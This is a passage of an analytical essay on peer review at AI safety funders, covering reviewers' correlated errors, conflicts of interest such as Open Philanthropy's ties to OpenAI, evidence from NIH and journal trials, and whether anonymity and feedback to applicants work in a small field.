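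This is good evidence that the regrantors noticed Timaeus early. It's weaker evidence that they reduced the risk from AI, because the $7.6 million measures how much another funder's staff liked the organisation later. If both sets of reviewers share a mistaken idea of what good research looks like, the calculation will still show a success. It also relies on one case out of 201, which Manifund picked because it had gone well.

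Some of the other successes on Manifund's list owe less to a lone supporter. Apollo Research, for example, had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when regrantors gave it $335,000. The regrantors may have mattered more to Neuronpedia. Its first funding was $2,500 from them, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its interpretability tools. It later won grants from LTFF, SFF and others. The first grant may have given it the chance to convince much larger funders, though nobody knows whether it would have found that money elsewhere.

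Some science funders have added a limited version of the champion rule to ordinary panels. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, describes "golden tickets", which let each reviewer choose one proposal per call for direct funding, whatever the other reviewers think. Funders hope that reviewers will use them for risky, innovative or niche ideas that would lose out when reviewers' scores are averaged.

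In the Villum Experiment, a Danish programme, each reviewer can cast one decisive vote (Villum Foundation, *Villum Experiment selection process*, 2025). Three members of a 21-person panel rate each application without knowing who wrote it. The foundation tries to fund every application that gets a decisive vote, provided the applicant's CV passes a later check. At most 21 applications a year can win this way.

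The ticket only helps if a proposal reaches a reviewer who loves it. If only one of the 21 reviewers would love an idea, and the foundation assigned applications at random, the idea would have a one in seven chance of reaching that reviewer. Matching proposals to reviewers by subject should improve the odds for a specialised project, but it may do less for an unusual one that doesn't fit any reviewer's subject.

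There is little evidence about whether golden tickets lead to better research. The Villum Foundation, which started the programme in 2017, paid for an independent study of its effects. Aarhus University announced the study in *A study of the influence of blind peer review*. One resulting article, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025), describes ranked scores as the only thing that determines funding, so it doesn't help to separate projects that won by a ticket from the rest. A useful test would follow both kinds of project for several years. If most of the benefit came from rare successes, it would take a long time to detect a difference with 21 tickets a year.

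### When several opinions count as one

Multiple reviewers are less useful when they rely on one another. Suppose five advisors recommend the deception probe proposal, but only one has read it. The others trust that person, or have heard good things about the applicant from the same former supervisor. If the one who read it missed the flaw in the training data, all five recommendations are wrong for the same reason.

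Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent opinions. If k advisors are equally reliable and the correlation between any two advisors' errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent advisors:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When the advisors' errors are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and five advisors count as five. They count as 2.5 when ρ is 0.25 and as about 1.7 when ρ is 0.5. Adding more advisors soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, even a hundred advisors count as fewer than two independent ones. Because ρ measures only the correlation between errors, the effective number doesn't fall when advisors agree because each has recognised a good proposal.

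No AI safety funder seems to have estimated ρ for its reviewers, but some funders' procedures probably raise it. At the ARM Fund, the lead investigator writes an assessment and scores the proposal, and other managers read the assessment before adding their own scores. This saves them from repeating the investigation, but if the investigator misunderstood the proposal's method, the other managers' scores may reflect the same mistake. In SFF's $9.6 million round, usually at most one recommender looked closely at an organisation, so the group discussions often depended on one person's research.

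Regrantors rely on one another too. According to Manifund, Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus first, and two other regrantors, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, added money because of his grant and endorsement. Relying on him may have been sensible, since Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic and was well placed to judge the project. But a later funder who saw the list of four supporters might think that four experts had separately reached the same conclusion, when two of them had relied on Hubinger's judgment.

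References can also cause one opinion to be counted twice. When Habryka recommended the grant for Vanessa Kosoy's research, he wrote that he was "substantially deferring to other people" about its likely effects, and for that reason didn't particularly trust his own predictions. The grant covered half of Kosoy's stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. If some of the references came from people at MIRI, the two organisations' support partly reflected the same opinion. Because Habryka disclosed that he was deferring to others, readers could at least discount his endorsement.

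Sceptical reviewers who discuss a proposal with one another may share errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors discussed MIRI with one another during the 2016 review. If the correlation between their errors was 0.5, the four would count as 1.6 independent opinions. A new reviewer from outside the group would then deserve more weight than a count of four against one suggests.

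That calculation would give the new reviewer's opinion too much weight if staff had looked for someone who already liked MIRI's work, or if the reviewer had formed an opinion by talking to people at the institute. Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewer was excellent and enthusiastic, but did not say how it had found the reviewer or whom the reviewer had consulted.

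## Do reviewers' ties to applicants and rival agendas bias their judgement?

Readers of Open Philanthropy's write-up of its 2017 grant to MIRI couldn't tell whether the anonymous reviewer who praised logical induction had any connection to MIRI. Connections affect reviews in medical research, where reviewers tend to favour applicants whose work is close to their own but also judge those applicants more accurately. Nobody seems to have measured either effect at an AI safety funder. Public cases at these funders show that ties exist, but not that they changed a decision.

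### Four kinds of tie

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a reviewer for or against an applicant, whether or not it does. The table gives examples for the researcher who wants to build deception probes.

| Tie | A reviewer who has it | How the funder could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Owns shares in a company that would sell the probes | Usually only if the reviewer declares it |
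| Employment | Used to employ the applicant, or hopes to hire her | Her CV shows past jobs but not future offers |
| Personal | Is a close friend of the applicant | Only if someone mentions it |
| Intellectual | Has spent five years on probes, or on a rival method | Publications show the work but not how much depends on it |

A reviewer has an intellectual conflict when they have a stake in a research agenda that the proposal supports or rivals, even if they have never met the applicant. If the deception probes work, a reviewer who has built a career on reading models' internals may find it easier to raise money and recruit students, while one who has argued for years that capable models will defeat probes may have to admit a mistake.

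A reviewer's commitment to a research agenda is the hardest tie to declare, because to the reviewer it looks like an honest opinion. Researchers usually choose an agenda because they believe in it, so their beliefs and interests align. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) quotes a neurotoxicologist describing what goes through a reviewer's mind in an NIH committee: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". A reviewer could sincerely believe that and still steer money towards neurotoxicology.

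In a young field, most people become experts by working on one of the competing agendas. If a funder asked reviewers to declare every agenda they had backed, nearly all would have something to declare, and the funder would still have to decide whose stake was large enough to matter. Some reviewers can set their own views aside. Habryka, for example, recommended Alexander Turner's grant at LTFF despite disagreeing with the direction of most of Turner's research.

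### Ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also discloses that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

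The advisors' views influenced the grant. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It didn't specify which advisors, or whether Amodei and Christiano had commented on their own employer. It had also talked to several other organisations, including AI labs and safety groups.

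An advisor with no ties could easily have named the same two labs. The ties may have mattered more for questions with less obvious answers, such as whether a board seat would give Open Philanthropy much influence over OpenAI. Open Philanthropy counted the relationships as an advantage because it expected them to help the two organisations communicate. They may have helped, but they could also have made the partnership look more promising than it was.

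The grant also created a new tie. Open Philanthropy planned a more thorough review after three years, before deciding whether to renew its support, and its executive director was expected to sit on the board of the organisation under review throughout that time.

In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy left older papers off the reading list partly because Christiano might have worked on them with MIRI. This let him stay on as a reviewer and addressed the risk that he would judge his own work, but he could still have been sympathetic to an agenda he had helped to develop.

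The same few people also held several roles. Amodei, who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, had earlier joined the review panel for a call for AI proposals by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Open Philanthropy wanted to take part in the call as a potential funder, and later contributed money. Within a few years, Amodei had reviewed research for two funders and worked for an organisation that one of them supported. This was not improper, but a rule against such overlaps would have excluded one of the few people both funders wanted to consult.

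Five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some had seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand the case for a grant. Grant investigators still had to tell the people who approved their grants about relevant relationships.

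Open Philanthropy also argued that refusing every grant involving a personal connection would make it miss some of its best opportunities. That's plausible in a small field, but outsiders can no longer check how often such connections arise. The surviving disclosures come mostly from the funder's early years, when it had fewer grantees and staff, so they are a poor guide to how common ties are now.

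Acquaintance can affect where money goes even when nobody has a tie close enough to declare. The former LTFF manager who thought the fund had recruited too narrowly didn't return after leaving, partly because of doubts, strengthened by the collapse of FTX, about moving money "primarily within existing social circles" with relatively little supervision. In this manager's experience, fund managers had little time or support but a fair amount of power. This is one person's view, but that person had seen the decisions being made. Applicants inside these circles are more likely to hear about a fund, know what its managers want to read and have a reference the managers trust. All of this can help them even if the manager who reads the application is impartial.

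### Advisors and companies in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project's ties are easier to see, because it names its advisors, funders and grantees. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists Yoshua Bengio as an advisor, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won a grant. AISI chose LawZero's project, Scientist AI, as one of three to describe in its announcement.

Neither the list of advisors nor the announcement describes Bengio as a reviewer of LawZero's proposal. If the advisors kept to their stated role of guiding the programme's direction, he took no part in judging it against other proposals.

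Advisors can still help an agenda by influencing what a funder asks for. On the programme's website, Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln both support approaches that seek provable guarantees of alignment. If advisors persuade a funder to make such guarantees a priority, every applicant who works on them benefits, including people the advisors have never met. A rule about ties to individual applicants wouldn't prevent this, and a funder shouldn't necessarily want it to, since it appointed the advisors for their opinions about which research matters.

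AI companies have a different kind of stake. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the programme's money, and Anthropic also contributes. Both could benefit from better safety methods, but could also suffer if a project exposed weaknesses in their models.

OpenAI says its money didn't influence the selection, which implies that OpenAI wasn't among the funders that scored first-round applications by their own methods. Outsiders can't confirm this, because AISI hasn't published the scores or said which funder paid for each project.

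### Knowledge and favouritism at the NIH

Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. On balance, the benefits of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

Li explains the method in detail in the 2013 draft of the paper. She linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Simply comparing applicants who had close reviewers with those who didn't would have been misleading. Good scientists get more citations, so applicants with close reviewers might have done better even if every reviewer had been impartial.

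Li used the structure of the committees to get around this. Each had about 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two groups had similar scientific records, but the permanent members had more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers. If two permanent members had cited one applicant and two temporary members had cited another, the reviewers close to the first applicant's work had more influence, but she wasn't necessarily a better scientist.

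Li also needed to measure the quality of rejected applications, which most studies of grant review can't do. She could do so because researchers who applied for these large grants had often almost finished the work they proposed, and published it even if the NIH turned them down. She matched the titles of applications to papers that the same applicants published soon afterwards, then counted the papers' citations.

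In the draft, each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the effect of quality is linear, improving it by a full standard deviation would have raised the chance by only about 12%. So the favouritism was modest, and it looks large compared with the effect of quality partly because measured quality didn't make much difference either.

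The close reviewers' knowledge also affected the results. According to the draft, the link between an application's quality and its success was more than 50% stronger when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. Having such a reviewer helped strong applicants. For weak applicants, the favouritism helped, but the reviewer's ability to recognise a weak application hurt.

Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). The loss is small partly because an NIH committee has dozens of other members who know something about the subject. An AI safety funder that excluded its only expert on probes might see a much larger drop in quality. But biased reviewers might also do more damage there,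 because fewer other reviewers could disagree with them.

Li's measure of quality is weak here because researchers who like the same kind of work tend to cite it as well as fund it. If a close reviewer favours a project and others in the subfield later cite the results, the reviewer will look perceptive even if the whole subfield is mistaken about what matters. An AI safety agenda could likewise look successful if its supporters approved one another's proposals and then cited one another's papers.

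Li also worried that a clubby field may discourage students from minority groups or rural institutions from entering it, a harm her estimate left out. A ban on close reviewers could therefore have long-term benefits that wouldn't show up in the citations of this year's applicants.

### Experts who mark their own field down

Reviewers who know a subject well can also judge proposals about it more harshly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. They received 150 short proposals about diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones, and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores.

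Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, and applicants didn't know who their reviewers were. Each reviewer scored a proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. To measure how close a reviewer was to a proposal, the researchers compared subject keywords from the reviewer's publications with keywords that a trained librarian had assigned to the proposal.

Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on the 10-point scale, which is large given that scores typically varied by 1.7 points after the researchers allowed for differences between proposals and between reviewers. If the competition had used scores from only the closest experts, proposals would have moved by more than 30 places on average in a ranking of 150.

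Reviewers might mark down proposals close to their own research because those proposals compete with it. Boudreau and colleagues thought the overall pattern didn't fit this kind of self-interest. They suggested that experts notice more merits and more faults, and that outsiders find faults harder to see than merits. For example, an outsider can easily see that detecting deception would be useful, but it takes someone who has trained probes to notice a flaw in the training data.

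Proposals that combined subjects researchers had rarely or never combined before also got lower scores, whoever reviewed them, though a smaller degree of novelty helped. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that these highly novel proposals were worse on average. If the lower scores were a mistake, hiding applicants' names wouldn't prevent it, because these reviewers didn't know the names.

These results don't necessarily contradict Li's. Her reviewers knew whose application they were reading and had cited that person's work, whereas Boudreau and colleagues measured only how close the research topics were. Li's reviewers also discussed applications in committee, where an influential member could argue for a favourite. The proposals differed too. The medical school asked for ideas described in about six pages, while the NIH asked for detailed plans for large projects.

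A reviewer who has spent years on probes could show both effects, finding more faults in the deception probe proposal than an outsider would but still wanting the area to get more money. AI safety grantmakers usually know who the applicants are and often interview them, so in that respect they are more like Li's committees. But neither study separated reviewers who supported an applicant's approach from those who worked on the same problem and backed a rival one. Those two groups might differ the most at a funder choosing between agendas.

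### When the biased reviewer is more accurate

A funder may have to choose between insiders, who know the subject but favour their own agenda, and outsiders, who are neutral but know less. If it uses the average score to estimate what a proposal is worth, the expected squared error is:

error = bias² + variance / n

Here n is the number of reviewers, the bias is how much they all tend to score too high or too low, and the variance is how much their scores scatter around that level. Adding reviewers reduces only the variance term.

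As an invented example, suppose insiders share a bias of 0.5 points and their scores have a standard deviation of 1, while outsiders have no bias but a standard deviation of 1.5. The variances are 1 and 2.25, and the errors are as follows.

| Reviewers | Error with insiders | Error with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

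The biased insiders are more accurate with fewer than five reviewers, and the outsiders are more accurate with more than five. The two groups are equally accurate when the number of reviewers equals the difference between their variances divided by the square of the insiders' bias, which here is 1.25 / 0.25 = 5. This number is very sensitive to the size of the bias. If the bias were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the funder would need more than 20 reviewers for outsiders to be more accurate. If it were 1, two would be enough.

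Many AI safety proposals have only one or two reviewers, so a funder would often do better with a knowledgeable insider than an outsider, even if the insider is moderately biased. A funder with five reviewers could also use both. With three insiders and two outsiders, the shared bias falls to 0.3 and the error falls to 0.39, which is lower than the error with five of either kind.

An error's effect on funding depends on which proposals it favours as well as on its size. If insiders gave every proposal an extra half point, the funder would still choose the same ones. They do harm when they add it only to proposals from their own agenda, because that moves money away from the others. This bias can grow over the years, as a well-funded agenda trains more researchers and some of them become reviewers. Outsiders make larger errors, but these are scattered, so some will help an agenda and others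 will hurt it.

Outsiders may also share a bias if people who don't know an area tend to undervalue unusual work, as MIRI believed.

### Rules for declaring ties and withdrawing

Open Philanthropy had one of the more detailed published policies. According to a 2025 summary, it asked its grant investigators to keep a list of relationships that might overlap with their grants and to update it at least once a year. The list covered family, romantic partners, close friends, financial supporters, past employers, and professional mentors and mentees. Open Philanthropy could hold it against employees if they failed to declare a conflict, but never if they declared too much.

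The legal team then decided with senior staff how an investigator had to handle a serious conflict. The mildest requirement was to tell the other people who had to approve the grant, the next was to have an independent reviewer evaluate it, and the strictest was recusal. The choice depended partly on how strong the tie was, how it might look, and "the availability of reasonable alternative reviewers". A tie that would have required recusal in a large field might therefore have required only disclosure in a small one.

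Staff also had to follow rules about their own investments, including shares in individual companies and bets on prediction markets. The list of things to declare didn't include research agendas, though a general request to declare other possible conflicts could have covered them. The summary describes rules for Open Philanthropy's own team and doesn't mention external advisors, which Amodei and Christiano were in 2017.

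| Funder | What reviewers declare | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (2025 summary) | Listed relationships, financial interests and other possible conflicts | Disclosure to approvers, an independent review or recusal |
| NSF | Conflicts of interest | The reviewer stays out of the discussion of that proposal |
| AISI's Alignment Project | Not defined in its guidance | AISI considers conflicts from the first review; sponsors don't judge proposals they have advised on |

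The NSF can use a simple rule because it can usually find another scientist in the same discipline. The UK AI Security Institute kept sponsors off the panel and gave applicants an email address for concerns about their sponsor. This did not help applicants rejected at the first stage, because they were never assigned a sponsor.

Disclosure is useful only if the person who receives it can allow for the tie. In her draft, Li uses a simple model in which a committee decides whether to follow the advice of a reviewer with a known bias. Suppose projects are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, the reviewer can see what each is worth, and the committee wants to fund only those worth more than 6. If the reviewer adds one point to projects in a favourite area, they will recommend every project in that area worth more than 5. These projects will be worth 7.5 on average, so the committee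 should still follow the advice.

If the reviewer adds four points, they will recommend every proposal above 2, and the average of those proposals falls to 6, which is no better than the committee's alternative use of the money. If the bias is any larger, the committee should ignore the recommendation. But a committee that doesn't know about the tie will follow the recommendation however large the bias is. Even if it knows about the tie, it has to guess the size of the bias, which is easier for a reviewer it has worked with for years than for an outside expert it consults once.

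Recusal removes the bias but also the reviewer's knowledge. Suppose only three people understand deception probes well, their scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and two of them have ties that raise their scores by 0.5. If all three score the proposal, the expected squared error of their average is 0.44. If the two with ties withdraw, it rises to 1. Replacing them with two of the less knowledgeable outsiders lowers it to 0.61, which is still worse than keeping them. Replacing them would reduce the error only if their bias were larger than about 0.8.

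A funder may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to avoid looking unfair, since researchers who think friends fund one another may stop applying. It could also set different rules for different ties. A reviewer who lives with the applicant should probably withdraw even if nobody else is as well qualified, because the bias could be large and few people would trust the result. A former colleague might only need to disclose the connection. Recusal is less effective when the person with the tie runs the funding organisation, because the staff who take over the decision may report to that person.

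Recusal hardly works for intellectual ties. In an area as small as agent foundations, removing everyone with a stake in the agenda would leave almost nobody who could understand the proposal. The funder can instead check whether reviewers with opposite stakes agree. If a researcher who has built probes and one who expects them to fail both think a probe proposal's training data are sound, the funder can be fairly confident about the data. It will learn much less if the first thinks the project is important and the second doesn't.

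## Does anonymity make reviewers more candid in a small community?

A reviewer with no tie to the applicant and no stake in the research agenda may still keep a criticism to herself, because in a small field the applicant could be her next reviewer, employer or colleague. Funders hide reviewers' names partly for this reason. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes reviewers more candid in AI safety. The randomised trials of anonymity were run at journals and conferences, which mostly had far more reviewers to choose from, and they usually measured the quality of reviews rather than their candour.

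### Hidden from whom?

In single-blind review, authors don't know who their reviewers are. In double-blind review, the reviewers don't know who the authors are either, and in signed review both sides know each other's names. According to *What is open peer review?*, single-blind review is by far the most common. A funder has to decide separately whether reviewers see applicants' names and whether applicants, fellow reviewers and the public each see reviewers' names.

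| Whose name, hidden from whom | Usual purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's, from the applicant | Critics needn't fear retaliation | NSF panels |
| Reviewer's, from fellow reviewers | Senior people have less sway | Some AI conferences |
| Reviewer's, from the public | A frank opinion doesn't follow its author around | The external reviews of MIRI in 2016 |
| Applicant's, from the reviewer | Fame and friendship don't affect the score | First stage of the Villum Experiment |

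Publishing a review is also a separate decision from publishing the reviewer's name. *The present and future of peer review* calls publishing the review "transparent review" and publishing the name "signed reviews", and most journals let reviewers decide whether to sign.

### What a criticism can cost

Suppose eight people work on deception probes, and a funder sends each proposal to two of the other seven, chosen at random. A reviewer who criticises a colleague's proposal has a 29% chance of having that colleague review their own next proposal, and a 64% chance of having her review at least one of their next three. In a field of 500 people, the chance over three proposals would be about 1%.

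A reviewer gains little by criticizing a proposal. If she stops a flawed $80,000 project, the funder keeps the money and the applicant may remember who objected. She can avoid that risk by declining the review, praising the research question while saying little about the method, or telling a grantmaker over the phone what she leaves out of her written review.

Authors seem to think less of critical reviews. In a trial at the BMJ, a large general medical journal, authors and editors rated the same reviews from 1 to 5 (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might…*). When a reviewer had recommended rejection, authors rated the review 0.6 points lower than editors did, even though nobody had told the authors about the recommendation. Some of those reviews may have been unfair, but the editors had less reason to be annoyed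 by them.

### Guessing who wrote a review

An unsigned review can still contain clues to who wrote it. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* lists several, including the reviewer's phrasing, knowledge of earlier research and angle on the subject.

Suppose an applicant knows that one of eight people wrote a review, and the opinions in it rule out five of them. Of the remaining three, one requests a transcript-reading baseline in 90% of her reviews, and the other two do so in 20% of theirs. If this review includes that request, the applicant can be 69% sure that she wrote it. If the pool were 800 people and the same opinions left 300, with the other 299 making the request in 20% of their reviews, she would be only about 1.5% likely to be the author.

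The applicant in the smaller field also has a 31% chance of blaming the wrong person. Somebody who never saw the proposal could then lose a collaborator without knowing why. A reviewer can make her review harder to recognise by leaving out her favourite arguments and any mention of her unpublished experiments, but those may be the most useful parts.

In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy named its four technical advisors but did not say who wrote which review. Anyone trying to identify a reviewer therefore had four candidates, one of whom had refused permission to publish. In one published review, the reviewer names one of the four and agrees with an argument of his. That seems to leave three possible authors for that review, unless the named advisor wrote it and mentioned himself to hide his identity.

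The external reviewers were harder to identify because Open Philanthropy didn't publish a list of them. But one of them estimated that only about 20 people worldwide had the background to start a project like the self-checking paper, so readers in that specialty could probably make a good guess at who the reviewer was.

The reviews that Open Philanthropy published were frank. One advisor wrote of the self-checking paper, "I feel really unexcited about this as safety research." There are no signed reviews of these papers for comparison, so it's impossible to tell how much of the frankness was due to anonymity. The advisors were also writing for a funder that had asked for their honest opinion and already knew who they were.

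### Trials of signed reviews

The BMJ ran several randomised trials of more open reviewing. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) was the first of these to ask some reviewers to reveal their names to authors. Signing had no important effect on the quality of the review, the recommendation or the time it took, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes open reviewing. It made reviewers significantly more likely to decline to review.

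A trial at a psychiatry journal was more favourable to signing. Editors rated the quality of signed reviews at 3.35 out of 5 on average, and unsigned ones at 3.14. This difference of 0.21 points was smaller than the 0.4 the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. Signed reviews were also more courteous, though most unsigned ones were polite too.

By the time of the later BMJ trial, the journal already gave reviewers' names to authors, so van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans told half of the reviewers that their signed reports might also appear on the BMJ's website. This made no noticeable difference to the quality of the reviews, but the reviewers who were told this spent 182 minutes on average, 25 minutes longer than the others.

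| Trial | Who would learn the name | Quality | Recommendations | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1999 | Authors | No important effect | No important effect | More reviewers declined |
| Psychiatry journal | Authors | Slightly better | 18% rejections when signed, 33% when unsigned | 76% agreed to sign |
| BMJ, 2010 | Anyone, if the BMJ accepted the paper | No effect | No significant effect | 55% declined to take part |

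The psychiatry journal's rejection figures are these trials' closest measure of candour, but they are hard to interpret. Signing may have made reviewers fairer, because they knew they would have to defend what they wrote. It may also have made them timid, in which case the editor lost almost half of the warnings. To distinguish these effects, the researchers would have needed to know which papers deserved rejection.

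Timid reviewers may also have dropped out before the trials could measure them. In the 2010 trial, reviewers learned that their reviews might be published before they agreed to take part, and 568 of the 1,039 the BMJ approached declined. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that those who stayed may have been unusually careful. They may also have been less afraid of the authors than most reviewers are, so the trial could find no effect on them even if signing would have made many of the others less candid. But some of the 568 would have declined any review that week, and the researchers could not tell how many.

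Losing reviewers who refuse to sign doesn't always lower the quality of reviews. At the psychiatry journal, people who refused to sign wrote 57 reviews outside the trial, and their average quality was 2.78, lower than for either group in the trial. A large journal can replace such reviewers, but if a quarter of the eight people who understand deception probes refused to sign, the funder would have six left before excluding anyone for a conflict of interest.

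The BMJ also let authors and reviewers confidentially report any harm from signing, and it received one report in nearly five years. Van Rooyen and colleagues suggested that feuds are less likely in general medicine than in smaller research communities because its pool of reviewers is so wide. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes a theoretical model in which signing lowered the quality of reviewing when reviewers competed and were very aware of status. The model's developers called its results highly hypothetical, but the conditions it assumes sound more like AI safety than general medicine.

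Publishing the text of reviews may put off fewer reviewers than publishing their names. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied 18,525 reviews at five journals before and during a pilot, and found that publishing reports didn't significantly reduce willingness to review. The pilot wasn't randomised, so other changes at the journals over the same period could have hidden an effect.

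### Hiding names from the other reviewers

A junior reviewer may worry more about the famous scientist on the same panel than about the applicant. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, tested the effect of hiding reviewers' names from one another at a 2022 conference on uncertainty in AI. They randomly divided the papers and reviewers into two halves, and let reviewers see one another's names in the online discussions in only one half. In both halves, the reviewers' names were hidden from the papers' authors but visible to the senior person overseeing each discussion.

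Final decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' scores when names were visible. Reviewers posted slightly more when names were hidden, 0.53 posts per reviewer per paper compared with 0.46, but most of the increase came from senior reviewers. Junior reviewers posted almost exactly as often either way, so the trial gives little support to the idea that visible names silence them. Politeness didn't differ between the two conditions.

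These results are suggestive at best, because the researchers tested several questions at once and the p-values were 0.04 for the effect on seniority and 0.051 for the effect on discussion. The BMJ had also tried telling reviewers who their co-reviewer was, and found a very small improvement in their reviews.

Reviewers in the survey that accompanied the trial slightly preferred anonymity and rated feeling safe to express an opinion as the most important consideration. About 7% said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see one another's names. In one known fraud, a reviewer with an undisclosed tie to a paper's authors reveals the other reviewers' names so that the authors can pressure them. An AI safety panel could have the same problem if a member were a friend of the applicant.

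A funder could copy the conference's method only if its reviewers discussed proposals in writing. SFF's recommenders and LTFF's managers knew who their colleagues were and could talk to one another. Even in writing, three specialists in agent foundations would probably recognise each other within a few messages.

### Hiding the applicant's name

An early trial suggested that reviewers write better reports when they don't know who the authors are, but two larger trials did not confirm this. *Effect of Blinding and Unmasking on the Quality of Peer Review* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) describes one of the larger trials, in which the BMJ sent 527 manuscripts to pairs of reviewers, some with the authors' names removed. But these trials measured the quality of the reports, and a reviewer can write a good report and still favour a famous author.

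Reviewers can sometimes identify an author whose name has been removed. *A multi-disciplinary perspective* cites one study in which 62% of a journal's reviewers couldn't. The share who could would probably be higher in a field where a dozen people have written about the subject and posted early versions of their papers online.

Grant reviewers also have a good reason to want to know who the applicant is. AISI rejects teams that lack the capacity to deliver, and LTFF's managers gave a lot of weight to individual talent, sometimes supporting a person's career by funding work that didn't much excite them. Without the applicant's name, a reviewer can check the training data in the deception probe plan, but not whether the applicant has ever finished a similar experiment.

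A funder can separate these questions by hiding the applicant's name for the first reading and revealing it for the second. The Villum Experiment does something similar, checking CVs only after its reviewers have scored the ideas. This would at least stop an impressive CV from making a weak method look better. But some technical details identify the applicant. A plan that depends on access to the internals of one company's unreleased model probably comes from one of a handful of teams.

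### LTFF's signed explanations

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers once reviewed grants under their own names. In the fund's grant report for early 2019, the manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote the explanation for it. In December 2020, the fund named its five volunteer managers, referred readers to its grant reports and took questions from the public for four days.

The managers were candid even though they signed their reports. One wrote that he was probably less confident about a named recipient's grant than about any other he had recommended that round. He wrote that another recipient, a PhD student, was pursuing a line of research very unlikely to lead to much progress on the main problems of alignment, and that he had recommended the grant because researchers he trusted were excited about it. But both recipients had just received money, which must have made the criticism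 easier to write and to read. The reports didn't explain in the same way why the fund had rejected anyone.

Asya Bergal, who became chair in 2021, stopped requiring these reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She hoped that managers would continue to publish their reasoning, but few did without encouragement. She also stopped requiring the fund to disclose every grant, and thought this attracted good applications that it would otherwise have missed. Both times she put making more good grants ahead of explaining them. She still favored that priority when she stepped down in 2023, though she regretted that there had been so few reports.

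Several people told Bergal they were disappointed that the fund had stopped publishing reports. Donors could no longer judge whether a manager's reasons made sense, and applicants had lost dozens of examples of what persuaded managers. If a grant was also missing from the public database, outsiders couldn't ask about it. By the time Bergal left, the fund had started publishing reports again, partly because it now had to raise more of its own money.

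### Rejections without reasons

Unsuccessful applicants usually learn much less than successful ones. AISI gave them no individual feedback, and the UK AI Security Institute didn't let sponsors share results with the applicants they had advised. LTFF once offered feedback more widely, but got so many requests that its managers limited feedback to applications that particularly interested them.

Linchuan Zhang, the LTFF manager, posts online as Linch. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) listed cases that LTFF and other funders had rejected and gave several reasons for not making such decisions public. The fund might hold private information that it couldn't share. Explanations took time and could cause anger, especially if a funder seemed to be attacking someone less powerful. Other funders might also copy a highly subjective judgement, and people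 might not apply at all if they risked public criticism.

Most of these are reasons not to publish an explanation, and they don't rule out sending one privately to the applicant. Zhang once wrote fairly detailed feedback for an applicant but didn't send it after someone advised him against it. He later thought that had probably been right. He said he would like to give more feedback if LTFF had about three times as many grantmakers, but that faster decisions and a second reader for each application mattered more.

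The time needed to give feedback is a real obstacle. LTFF turned down roughly 670 applications in the eleven months to March 2024. Half an hour of feedback on each would have taken about seven hours a week, or between a twelfth and a quarter of the time its managers seem to have had. A very short answer would take much less time. AISI's sponsors had to judge every eligible EOI on five criteria anyway, and telling 700 applicants which one they had failed would take about 23 hours at two minutes each.

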